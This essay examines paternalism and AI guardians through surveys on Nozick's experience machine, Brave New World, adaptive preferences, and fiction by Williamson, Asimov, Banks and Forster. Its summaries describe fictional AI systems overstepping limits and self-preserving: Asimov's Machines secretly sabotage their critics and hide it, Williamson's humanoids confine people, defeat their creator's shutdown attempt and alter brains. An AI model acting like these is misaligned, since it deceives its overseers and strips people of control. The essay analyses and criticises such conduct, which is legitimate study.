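Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the tank with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 29% of the people they asked would enter the machine, but 53% would take the pill. The article's objection is that this is a different question, because people who take the pill still live in the real world, though their feelings no longer match it. That is a fair point about Nozick, but the difference makes the pill a much better test of soma. On these figures, people are about evenly divided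 over taking something close to Huxley's drug.

### What status quo bias explains

Nozick infers from people's refusal to enter the machine that something besides experience matters. Status quo bias weakens that inference, since people might refuse merely because they are used to the life they have. About a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey also gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a fear that the machine would break. According to the encyclopedia, Löhr found such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the lay people. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr also notes that some people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it.

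But status quo bias explains only part of the shift in Weijers's results. The share of students choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story of Boris than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions, 12 to having students decide for a stranger, and 12 to making the stranger's life already half artificial. Only the last change tests status quo bias alone, though the second may also reduce its influence. And 45% of students still chose reality for Boris, even though he would enjoy it much less.

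Rowland argues that even those who picked the machine for Boris may think reality matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a life 4 points for being real and up to 10 for pleasure. A real life with 3 points of pleasure scores 7, less than a machine life with 9. If both lives contain 6 points of pleasure, the real one scores 10 and the machine one 6. This would explain why people shifted so strongly toward the real life when Rowland made the two lives equally happy.

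The encyclopedia says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. The result is also limited because people gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who was 95% sure of hedonism would choose it in case hedonism was wrong. Rowland's survey is therefore decent evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

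The bias would also affect contented people in a managed society. If asked whether they would leave for an unfamiliar life, they would be in the position of De Brigard's students. Many would stay, some only because it was the life they knew. Because of this bias, neither the residents' loyalty nor outsiders' horror is strong evidence about whether the arrangement is good.

### The hedonist case against Huxley's world

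A hedonist can dislike the society in *Brave New World* without giving up hedonism. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all animals, including people, and readers often accuse him of proposing Huxley's world. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), Pearce rejects that world's "shallow, opiated contentment". He also complains that its citizens have no depth of feeling and no ferment of ideas, according to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*. He objects to the poor quality of their happiness and sees nothing wrong with engineering a better kind.

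Pearce starts from twin studies suggesting that each person tends to return to a partly inherited level of mood. Better housing or higher pay cannot lift people far above it for long, so he would raise the level by changing genes. He argues against putting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, because people in uniform bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and would not want to bring up children. He wants to keep the ups and downs but move the whole range upwards, so that a bad day would still feel worse than a good one without being unpleasant. His models are the few people who are nearly always very happy by temperament. They tend to be energetic and creative, and they react sensibly to what happens around them.

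This is a good answer to Mond, who assumes that a happy population must be dull. *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013) likewise argues that critics of mood-raising pills should set aside the novel's stunted embryos and indoctrination, which have nothing to do with pills. It is less clear that Pearce, as a hedonist, can call the Delta's happiness shallow. He can if he means that it is weaker or less pleasant than it could be, but if he means that it lacks ideas and art, he seems to be borrowing from the objective list. Nozick made a related complaint that nobody had yet properly explained how to rank pleasures as higher and lower.

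Pearce also expects happier people to be harder to rule. On his website, HedWeb, he argues that low mood has helped keep people submissive since prehistory, so a population in excellent mental health would be harder for an elite to exploit. This is speculation. Energetic, confident people may well resist orders, but they may also find less to complain about. And if a manager ran the programme, it could give everyone a placid temperament instead of the lively one Pearce has in mind.

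### The fox and the grapes

An adaptive preference is a want formed by getting used to the options one has been left with. The philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from Aesop in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Anyone who measures the fox's welfare by whether it has what it wants will find that it has lost nothing, even though it stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them.

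Elster did not condemn every want that fits a person's circumstances. People sometimes deliberately train themselves to be satisfied with less, as Stoics and Buddhists do. They may also try two ways of life and learn that they prefer the humbler one. The fox does neither, because its preference changes without its noticing. One way to tell the difference is to lower the branch. If the fox eats the grapes, its dislike was only an adjustment to not having them.

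The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor people, especially women. Sen often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little and not to dwell on their own condition, not because they were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described badly undernourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that they could ask for better. Afterwards they were far more discontented, and petitioned officials for water, electricity and a health visitor.

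In both cases, an outsider can check people's satisfaction against something else, such as a medical examination or a water test. This is much harder with the Delta, who is well fed and in whom a doctor would find nothing wrong. Lowering the branch would show that the fox wanted the grapes all along, but handing the Delta a book would reveal no such hidden wish, because the state has planted his dislike of books so deeply that he would recoil from it.

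There is also a risk of explaining away anything that contented people say. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), discusses disabled people who report good lives and whom others assume to be making the best of a misfortune. The disabled people may know more than those others about how good their lives are. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns that women who seem resigned to an unfair custom may be bargaining shrewdly in a bad situation. Nussbaum guards against this risk by asking that people have real options, without requiring anyone to use them. For example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but has the option to eat.

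### If every want comes from somewhere

Mond's general reply to all of this, as he tells the Savage, is that people believe things only because someone has conditioned them to. He would surely say the same of wants. Russell also saw that children don't choose what forms their tastes.

Even if every want is shaped by outside influences, those influences need not be equally good. Beliefs have causes too, and people still trust a belief that comes from measuring a room more than one that comes from a guess. But it is hard to find a standard for wants that rules out the Deltas' nursery in *Brave New World* without also ruling out every normal childhood.

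One proposal is to ask whether people would still endorse a want after learning how they got it. This test works for secret manipulation. Someone who found out that a company had deliberately got them hooked on a game might well be disgusted and stop playing. But the World State in *Brave New World* hides very little from its upper castes. In the opening chapters, students tour the hatchery and the nurseries and admire what they see. The conditioning that gave them their wants also produced their approval, so the approval is almost no evidence that the arrangement is good. Requiring them to judge from a standpoint that the state did not shape would not help, because they don't have one.

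Another standard is whether people knew of alternatives. Deltas cannot read about other ways of living, and even Alphas can't get at the books in Mond's safe, whereas Nussbaum's villagers changed their minds once they knew what to ask for. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because nobody knows more than a few of the lives they might have led. A farmer who loves farming and has never considered anything else hasn't been wronged. It seems more reasonable to ask whether anyone is keeping alternatives from people, as the world state plainly does.

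The third proposal is to ask whether a person could revise the want if they found reasons to. The Delta does worst on this test, because his fear of books will last for life and keeps him from the most likely source of reasons. Most people brought up in a religion, by contrast, can leave it, even if they lose a lot by leaving. Some excellent wants, such as a parent's love for a child, are also nearly impossible to revise, so that alone can't be the fault. The objection to the nursery is that its designers made the want permanent so that the Delta would never question his place.

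Mond does well by the second and third standards. He has read the books and once lived differently, as a scientist, and he could probably still change his mind. So his contentment is better evidence for the world state than the contentment of a million Deltas, but he is also one of the people who run it.

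## Machines that rule for people's good

A human ruler such as Mustapha Mond may be protecting his own position when he claims to act for everyone's benefit. Some science-fiction writers removed that suspicion by making the rulers machines with no fortune or career to protect. Jack Williamson's humanoids, Isaac Asimov's Machines and the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture all look after people reliably. People live very differently under each, largely because each kind of machine pursues a different idea of what is good for people.

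### Williamson's humanoids

*Astounding Science Fiction* published Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* in July 1947. Underhill, a struggling salesman of clumsy household androids, finds a new shop in his town run by sleek black robots. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every household a free trial. To keep the service after that, people must sign over all their property in return for lifelong care.

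Most people are delighted. The humanoid that moves into Underhill's house cooks a magnificent dinner, gives his daughter her music lesson and does his wife's hair. Underhill refuses to sign, and the humanoids ruin him without breaking any laws. They give away toys like the ones he tries to sell, take over the bank that is calling in his loans, and assist the judges and lawyers in his bankruptcy case.

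The humanoids restrict the people they serve. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid politely tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids rebuild his house with doors he cannot open himself. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) notes that Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. If people are still frustrated, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel and the memory of rebelling.

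Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. His physics research had led to a war that killed almost everyone on his home planet, and he no longer trusted people with powerful machines. He therefore designed robots that no politician or general could misuse. One central brain controls them all and resists all interference, even Sledge's. He and Underhill build a weapon to destroy the brain, but it fails, and the humanoids take Sledge to hospital. He wakes up cheerful after an operation and hears that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*. Underhill hurriedly assures his own humanoid that he is happy too, and goes home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

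Sledge had exempted himself by adding a rule that the humanoids may neither help nor hinder him unless he asks, so he can still solder wires, skip meals and work himself ill in his shabby rooms over the garage. If he had given everyone the same right, the humanoids might still have bought up the town, but people could have kept their door handles.

Readers disagree about what Williamson was warning against. Stoddard sees the humanoids as a picture of the planned economy, and the Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018. Wikiwand's *With Folded Hands* quotes Williamson on inventions made "with the best intentions" that might prove disastrous in the long run. In a comment on the Galaxy Press website, a retired army officer recalls that Williamson seemed shocked by the political interpretation and said the story was about misused technology. One man's memory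 of a chat at a drugstore is thin evidence, and the story supports both readings. The novel that followed, *The Humanoids*, is more hopeful, according to Kirkus Reviews, though Stoddard is not sure whether its kinder view of the robots is sincere or grimly ironic.

### Asimov's Machines

Williamson was partly answering Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared in the same magazine five years earlier. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless this would break the First, and the Third to protect itself unless this would break the other two. Stoddard points out that the humanoids' motto contains nearly the same rules, yet the two writers drew opposite conclusions from them. Asimov's robots mostly don't apply the First Law literally, but if they did, they would also have to take Underhill's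 car keys, because preventing harm comes before obeying orders.

Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, is set in 2052. Four enormous computers called the Machines, bound by the Laws of Robotics, plan the economies of the world's four regions. Famine, war and unemployment have ended. The Machines only give advice, but people who ignore it do worse, so almost everyone takes it. Deseret News (2026) opened an article about AI with the story.

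Small things have started to go wrong. The steel industry makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should. Stephen Byerley, who coordinates the world government, asks for an inspection of the Machines and learns that nobody can carry one out. Engineers built a computer to help design a better computer, repeated this about ten times, and can no longer follow the result in detail. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answers that "the matter admits of no explanation".

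Byerley notices that the mistakes involve members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful executives who resent taking orders from computers. He suspects they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice, and he wants to ban the society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him this would be pointless because the Machines take disobedience into account. To use invented figures, if 90 tonnes of steel are needed from a director who always makes 10% less than a Machine advises, the Machine can advise 100 tonnes.

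Calvin concludes that the Machines are making these mistakes on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs. They do it gently. One man loses his factory to a more efficient rival, which then hires him as an engineer. In her view, the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would cause economic chaos, which would harm humanity, so they protect themselves first. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. Tegmark's protector god hides for a similar reason.

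Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided it. Her reply has some merit, since a farmer ruined by drought had no say in the drought. But farmers could at least discuss what had happened to them and dig wells, whereas people under the Machines don't know that there is anything to discuss. Calvin also admits that only the Machines know what future they are choosing for humanity. It might be a farming society with far fewer people, or a rigid caste system. She is content to let them choose, though someone born into the lowest caste might object.

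Her theory is, as she says herself, a guess. If Byerley accepts it, he cannot tell whether a late canal is a mistake or part of a plan too clever for him to see. An official in Shanghai has already stopped worrying about waste because the total is still tiny, although it has risen from about 0.001% of output to somewhere under 0.1% in ten years. His figures could look the same if the Machines were failing. AI systems now help to develop their successors, so engineers may soon face Byerley's difficulty in practice.

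### One climb and three guardians

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on what a guardian is trying to achieve. A climb is worth 10 points to a climber, and on a fine day she has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do her 500 points of harm. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such climbs, is 5 points. In a storm, her chance of an accident rises to 1 in 40, and the expected harm rises to 12.5 points.

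| Guardian | Fine day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | Forbids the climb, because 5 is more than 0 | Forbids it |
| Weighs benefit against harm | Allows it, because 10 − 5 = 5 | Forbids it, because 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 |
| Respects her choice | Does not do the sum | Does not do the sum |

The humanoids are guardians of the first kind. They ignore the 10 points she would gain from the climb, so they would forbid it even if it were worth a million, because staying at home is always safer. Suppose staying at home makes her unhappy, a harm of 2 points. The humanoids count that harm too, but 2 is less than the climb's 5, so they keep her indoors. They can then reduce the 2 to 0 by operating on her brain, so their motto can lead to surgery even though it contains no cruelty.

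A guardian that weighs benefits against harms is more reasonable, but it needs an estimate of what the climb is worth to her. If it accepts her own estimate, she can get permission for anything by exaggerating. If it makes its own and puts the value at 4, it will forbid a climb that she would have been right to make. It might also compare the climb with other ways to spend the day. Badminton, worth 8 with an expected harm of 0.5, scores 7.5 against the climb's 5, so a guardian that must choose the highest total would send her to play badminton. If she hates badminton, it could try to change her tastes, as the recommenders did with their users.

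Asimov's Machines also weigh benefits and harms, but they add them up over everybody. Taking away a man's factory might harm him by 5 points and spare 10,000 other people 0.01 points of harm each, or 100 in total. The Machines would probably leave the climber alone unless her actions affected many other people.

The third guardian leaves the decision to her. It can still warn her about the storm and send a helicopter if she calls for one. But it needs a rule for deciding whose choices to respect. Few people would want it to stand by while a six-year-old, or a man who had lost his job that morning and did not care whether he came back, set off up the mountain. A climber's choice may also endanger others, such as a partner tied to the same rope. Each exception allows a little paternalism, though far less than the humanoids practise.

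### How the Culture works

Banks came closest to describing a whole society with guardians of the third kind. His *A few notes on The Culture* explains how that society works in more detail than the novels do. About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, mostly on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. The most powerful AI systems, called Minds, run the great starships and most of the Orbitals. Simple machines without consciousness do the factory work. People work only if they want to, and Banks says their work is hard to tell apart from play.

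The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties and may find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. The usual response to murder is to offer the killer treatment and assign them a slap-drone, a small robot that follows them for life and makes sure they never kill again. The humanoids want to supervise everybody to prevent harm, whereas the Culture assigns slap-drones only to people who have already been violent.

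Politics in the Culture consists of referenda. Anyone can call a vote on any subject at any time, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. The Orbital's AI usually carries out the decision, while a few people take turns as liaison officers. Banks says the Culture tries to give people power in inverse proportion to how much they want it. Voting counts for less on a starship, whose Mind is as much a part of it as a brain is of a body. Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen", he writes, when their guests ask for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova.

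Most people in the Culture are born with drug glands that release a chosen substance into the blood when they think about it, with no addiction or side effects. The drugs resemble Huxley's soma, but each person controls their own supply, and nobody sprays it over a crowd. In Banks's account, if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, the Culture would know that something was badly wrong with reality and could try to improve it. Mond also took a rise in soma consumption in Ireland as a sign of a problem, but he concluded that people needed longer working hours.

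Banks thought people hate feeling exploited but also hate feeling useless. The Culture's main answer to the feeling of uselessness is Contact, an organisation that studies other civilisations and often interferes with them for what it considers their own good. Relatively few people work for Contact, but Banks writes that the rest need its good works "to let them feel vicariously useful".

People can also leave. Those who renounce the Culture lose access to its technology. Contact watches them as they settle in their new society to make sure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it can intervene if it chooses. This is partly to protect the locals, since some of those who leave want to become emperors. But it also means that people who leave to escape the Minds' attention may not escape it.

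Leaving in a group is easier. When the Culture voted on going to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, a minority of ships and habitats declared themselves neutral and split off. The people aboard kept their homes and machines, and many never fully rejoined. Banks thought living in space made this possible. A state can surround a rebellious town, but a ship that makes its own air, food and energy can fly away, and attacking it might destroy everything the attacker wanted to control. Almost everybody today lives on land that some state controls and needs supplies from elsewhere, so the Culture's most important exit right would be hard to copy on Earth.

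Banks writes that humans are unnecessary for running the Culture's starships and that their status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He says the same of drones, robots about as intelligent as people, so this status comes from being much less capable than a Mind.

### The case for the Minds

The Culture interferes less in people's lives than the other two arrangements do. Its people can climb mountains, take drugs, change sex, refuse to live longer, or tell the nearest Mind to stop listening. Unlike people under Asimov's Machines, they know who runs things. They are also safer and richer than any population in history. Banks says nothing in the Culture is compulsory, which is nearly true, although murderers are followed by slap-drones that stop them from killing again.

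Its defenders can also argue that people need the Minds for protection from one another. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, discussed below, thinks that human civilisations have usually fallen because somebody wanted glory and power, and that some people will always be willing to overturn an arrangement that is good for everyone else. A Mind could stop them. Other admirers point to the Minds' competence. If their lives depended on a game of chess against a world champion, they would rather let a computer choose the moves. Few people would object to relying on a computer in an emergency, but the Minds have been making decisions for everyone for thousands of years.

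In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath admires Banks for thinking about how technology would change society, when many science-fiction writers imagine empires that have spaceships. He finds the slap-drone a plausible extension of the electronic ankle tag. If drones could reliably prevent offenders from committing further crimes, there would be little need for courts and prisons, and the state would lose one of its main jobs. Heath also thinks most readers will sympathise with Contact, because it would seem wrong for a far more powerful civilisation not to intervene in a war between a dictatorship and a democracy on some primitive planet.

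Heath argues that cultures once spread because they helped societies to feed, defend and govern themselves. When machines do all of that, the culture that spreads will just be the one people find most attractive, much as a chain letter spreads because people keep copying it. The Culture wins in this sense, and the essay's title does not mean that it deserves to. Contact helps by changing other societies until they resemble the Culture. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture is charming and says it only wants to help. A commenter on the essay objects that every society tries to pass itself on, so the comparison would condemn all of them. That seems right, though most societies have not had the Culture's means of spreading.

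Heath also doubts that a life of hobbies can mean much, because hobbies are optional: "You could just stop doing it, and nothing would change". He thinks this explains why Contact matters so much to people who will never work for it. More than 850 billion died in the war with the Idirans. In Heath's view, neither side could risk losing the belief that gave its people a purpose.

### The case against them

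Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, wrote a well-known criticism of the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). He objects to having Minds around from the start, but not to advanced technology itself. He wants people to become more intelligent over time, perhaps eventually as intelligent as Minds. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the four children, the supposed heroes, play little part.

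Yudkowsky mainly argues that the Minds do not need people, but "the humans need to be needed". Contact cannot solve this, because a Mind could do any human agent's job better and faster. Good works are also a poor source of purpose for a whole civilisation, because they require victims to help. Yudkowsky sees two solutions. Superintelligences could stay out of ordinary people's lives, or somebody could create people who do not mind being overshadowed. He prefers the first for people who already exist. He asks readers whether they would want the Minds if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them.

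A reader might object that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything they provide. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and replies that the Minds would then be a drawback worth accepting rather than part of the attraction. That distinction is fair, but people who accept the drawback have still accepted the Minds.

Several comments under the essay offer better replies. One reader recalls a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) in which the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and the conversation turns to people who climb mountains when they could take a helicopter. Another reader points out that people still hold chess tournaments. A third asks why self-reliance should matter so much, since nobody feels diminished by calling a plumber.

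These replies help the climber and the composer, who want to do something difficult. They do less for someone who wants to be useful, as the men in the Rohingya refugee experiment seemed to, because a family needs its members less when a machine does everything better. The Culture, however, has had thousands of years to stop expecting people to provide for their families.

Another commenter asks what would happen if people could grow into Minds. With billions of people choosing their own pace, somebody would get there first and overshadow the rest, and the problem would start again. Yudkowsky suggests separating the fastest from everyone else, or slowing down time for them so that nobody pulls too far ahead. Either solution would need a powerful authority to enforce it, and that authority would look rather like another Mind. A sceptic in the same discussion complains that Yudkowsky offers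 only his own intuitions about what would be enjoyable. Yudkowsky answers that he can't see what other kind of argument is possible about things people value for their own sake. Surveys could at least show how many people share his intuitions, as they did for Nozick's machine.

### Whether people in the Culture are really free

The literary critic Alan Jacobs is more suspicious of how the Minds use their power. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), he notes that the Minds monitor everybody to make sure they are content, though people can ask for privacy and seem to get it. The Minds also invented Marain, the Culture's main language, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the champion player Gurgeh lives for a time in a brutal empire and speaks its language. A drone notices that his character is beginning to change. He starts to play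 like a citizen of the Culture again only after speaking Marain for some time.

Real languages probably influence thought much less than Marain does, but the Minds have other ways to influence people, including education and nearly everything people watch, play and ask about. They could shape people's wants without forbidding anything. A guardian that respects the climber's choice may have taught her to make it, and the table above cannot show whether it did. Banks's notes offer a partial defence, since not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain and some habitats barely belong to the Culture.

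The Minds are much less gentle with outsiders. Jacobs describes how Contact secretly encouraged a movement for equality among the Chelgrians, who had a strict caste system, and set off a civil war that killed billions. The Culture had to admit what it had done. Jacobs concludes from this failure that the Minds may be good at predicting people only when those people speak their language and live in the world they have arranged. If so, their success at home reflects control more than wisdom. Contact's agents describe these operations as exceptions to ordinary moral rules, and the people affected get no vote on them.

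Jacobs also finds scarcity returning to a society that claims to have abolished it. When Ziller's new symphony premieres, anyone can experience a perfect simulation at home, but people want to be in the stadium. They trade favours for tickets, and even agree to go camping with people they can't stand. Jacobs takes this as evidence that no society can remove longing. The episode could also reassure those who fear a life with nothing left to want, because Bostrom's solved world depends on people still caring about who made something and whether they were really there.

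Some readers go further and treat the Culture as a disguised dystopia. They find its thirty trillion people suspiciously alike. Hardly anyone seems to be a dangerous psychopath, no cult ever threatens the whole society, and nobody raises an army of clones, though the technology is available. They suspect that the Minds have altered people's genes or use propaganda too subtle for anyone to notice. They also point out that other superintelligences in the novels do not share the Minds' values, so intelligence alone can't have made the Minds kind. The founders' values may have become locked in.

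Other fans reply that any lasting society has to protect some of its values, and that one which allowed a cult to prepare for genocide would not be freer for long. They also ask whether removing the genes that make a few people violent would be so terrible if it improved those people's lives too. A simpler explanation is that Banks did not write about every kind of person. Every fictional utopia leaves things out, so an omission alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

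In the Culture novel *Excession* (1996), a ship reads people's minds without permission, which the Culture considers a disgusting violation. The other Minds give it an obscene nickname and avoid its company, but they do not stop it. People cannot assign a slap-drone to a starship. The Culture restrains its Minds largely through social disapproval, which works only while the other Minds care enough to object.

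### Autonomy as a design goal

AI developers already face a mild version of the climbing problem whenever someone asks a chatbot for help with something risky. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that doing what a user intends is not enough, because a system may also change those intentions. People have no reliable natural defence against losing their agency, meaning their ability to influence their own future. The researchers therefore want designers to make preserving long-term agency a separate goal from the beginning. Their simple simulations show how agency can shrink when a system learns by trial and error which actions to recommend.

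Suppose a man enjoys climbing, playing the piano and seeing friends about equally. His assistant suggests climbing slightly more often because he is slightly more likely to agree to it. As he improves, he enjoys climbing more and agrees more readily. After two years he can hardly play the piano and his friends have stopped calling, though every suggestion matched what he wanted that evening. A system that considered long-term effects might have detected that he was losing options and suggested a concert.

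However, preserving a person's agency can mean overriding her choices. Death ends a person's ability to choose anything, so a guardian that tried to keep as many of the climber's future options open as possible would have a strong reason to forbid the climb, even on a fine day. It might also object if she wanted to enter a convent or have five children. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge for themselves what preserves people's agency, because people will find it too hard. That would give the guardian a bigger role. Designers would need to decide when a person may knowingly give up some of her future freedom, as people do when they make a serious promise.

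AI companies have published guidance on how far today's models should defer to users. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including choices Claude would not make. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Similarly, under OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, a model should mention it if a request seems to work against the user's own longer-term goals, but should not keep arguing once the user has decided.

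Anthropic's rule falls somewhere between the second and third guardians. A chatbot that followed it would help the climber plan her route on a fine day. In a storm, it would probably warn her firmly before answering her question about ropes, but it would not hide her boots. A model may not follow the rule, though, particularly if its training also rewards something else, such as user approval, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

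The companies' rules also cover a much smaller part of life than a manager would control. A chatbot can respect someone's decision to climb a mountain because other people look after the mountain, the road to it and the rescue service. If one system ran all of these, it could respect every choice the climber made in conversation and still decide, when planning next year's roads, that the road to the mountain was unnecessary.

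## Dependence: how people lose the ability to do without the system

A guardian can respect every choice a climber makes and still leave her less able to climb without its help. If a rescue helicopter has always been ten minutes away, she may never learn to judge the weather. In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined something similar happening to all of humanity. Studies of doctors, pupils and chatbot users offer some evidence of how such dependence begins, but that evidence is more mixed than the story might suggest.

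### Forster's machine, from comfort to collapse

The story first appeared in a magazine, and Forster (1928) reprinted it in *The eternal moment, and other stories*. Everyone lives underground, each alone in a small six-sided room where buttons bring food, music, a hot bath or a bed. Vashti, who lectures on music, knows several thousand people through screens and speaking-tubes. When her son Kuno asks her to cross the world and visit him, she doesn't understand why, because she can already see him on her screen. The screen doesn't show small changes of expression, but people long ago accepted it as "good enough".

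After years of this, Vashti finds the alternatives unpleasant. On the air-ship to Kuno's city, she is outraged when an attendant puts out a hand to steady her, since people no longer touch each other. Another passenger drops a book, and the floor does not lift it back to him as it would at home. Instead of picking it up, he feels his arm to find out what has gone wrong with it. The authorities add to this weakness by killing babies who seem likely to grow up strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be miserable in a small room.

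People also come to despise direct experience. Vashti has the blinds closed on the Himalayas because mountains give her no ideas. Later, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and few object. Even people who lecture about the sea decide they can compile new lectures from old ones. A celebrated speaker tells his audience to get their ideas second-hand, or preferably tenth-hand.

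By this time nobody understands the Machine as a whole. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part, and the better people know their own duties, the less they know about their neighbours'. They serve the Machine, in Forster's words, with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and they begin to pray to it.

Then small things go wrong. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint. Eventually she accepts the sighs as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. These adaptive preferences do practical harm, because people who no longer mind a fault stop reporting it.

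But they can't get used to going without sleep, and they protest when the beds fail to appear. The committee now admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Listeners find this frankness touching and agree to wait. But with the repair system broken, every new fault is permanent. The light dims and the air turns foul. Someone asks the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Finally all communication stops, and the sudden silence kills thousands of people who have heard the Machine humming since birth. Vashti and Kuno die together in the ruins.

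Kuno had shown that people could recover some of what they had lost. He walked up and down a railway platform until he was tired, exercised every day until he could hang by his hands, and climbed an old ventilation shaft to the surface. He says he met people living there, and he expects them to outlast the Machine. In Forster's story, people lose their strength, their respirators and their engineers while the Machine still works, so they have no reason to regret these losses until they need all three at once. Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, accepts Forster's warning against becoming subservient to tools, but thinks the collapse also teaches that people must stay aware of their wider environment and adapt to it.

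The Machine's breakdown may be the part of Forster's story least relevant to AI, because a superintelligence could probably maintain itself much better. But people can also lose access to a system that still works, for example if a war cuts it off or its owner raises the price, and those who cannot do without it have little bargaining power.

### Butler's six weeks and WALL-E's recovery

The theme of Forster's story goes back to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, in which a traveller discovers a country whose people destroyed their more advanced machines after reading a scholar's warning about them. The scholar claims that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine, including knives and clothing, and the knowledge of how to make more. Butler wrote before cities had electricity grids, so by this standard people have been dependent on machines for a very long time.

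The scholar expects human bodies to degenerate because machines will "equalise men's powers" (quoted in Taylor and Dorin) and let weak people survive as well as strong ones. That kind of evolution takes many generations, but a person who stops walking loses muscle within weeks, so disuse is a much more immediate danger than inherited decline.

Taylor and Dorin also describe John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), in which a machine on a distant planet provides for people until they become helpless and worship it. The machine decides that its presence is bad for them and leaves so that they can learn to live independently again. This remedy is drastic, because people who had forgotten how to farm might starve before they relearned it.

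The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) shows a gentler recovery. Some 700 years after people left an Earth covered in rubbish, their descendants live on a starship, where they float about in chairs and talk through screens to people right beside them. They have lost so much bone that they can barely stand. Two passengers notice their surroundings only after a robot disturbs their screens. The captain, who has little to do, asks the ship's computer about Earth and becomes fascinated by farming and dancing. The autopilot has secret orders never to return, so the captain struggles to his feet and switches it off. In the closing credits, people on Earth plant crops, fish and build towns with the robots' help.

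The passengers in *WALL-E* relearn these things from machines that still work, and the captain can still switch off the autopilot, whereas Forster's people start learning only after the Machine has begun to fail. The film is for children and probably makes farming look too easy, but it correctly shows that people can give up dependence far more safely before a crisis than during one.

### Skills that doctors lose and pupils never gain

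Dependence can mean that people lose a skill, that no one is left who understands how the whole system works, or that people come to need the system emotionally. People recover from these at very different speeds. Researchers have studied lost skill most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

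*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, it was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In unaided examinations over roughly the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

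The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed that winter. The later patients included more men and were slightly younger, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

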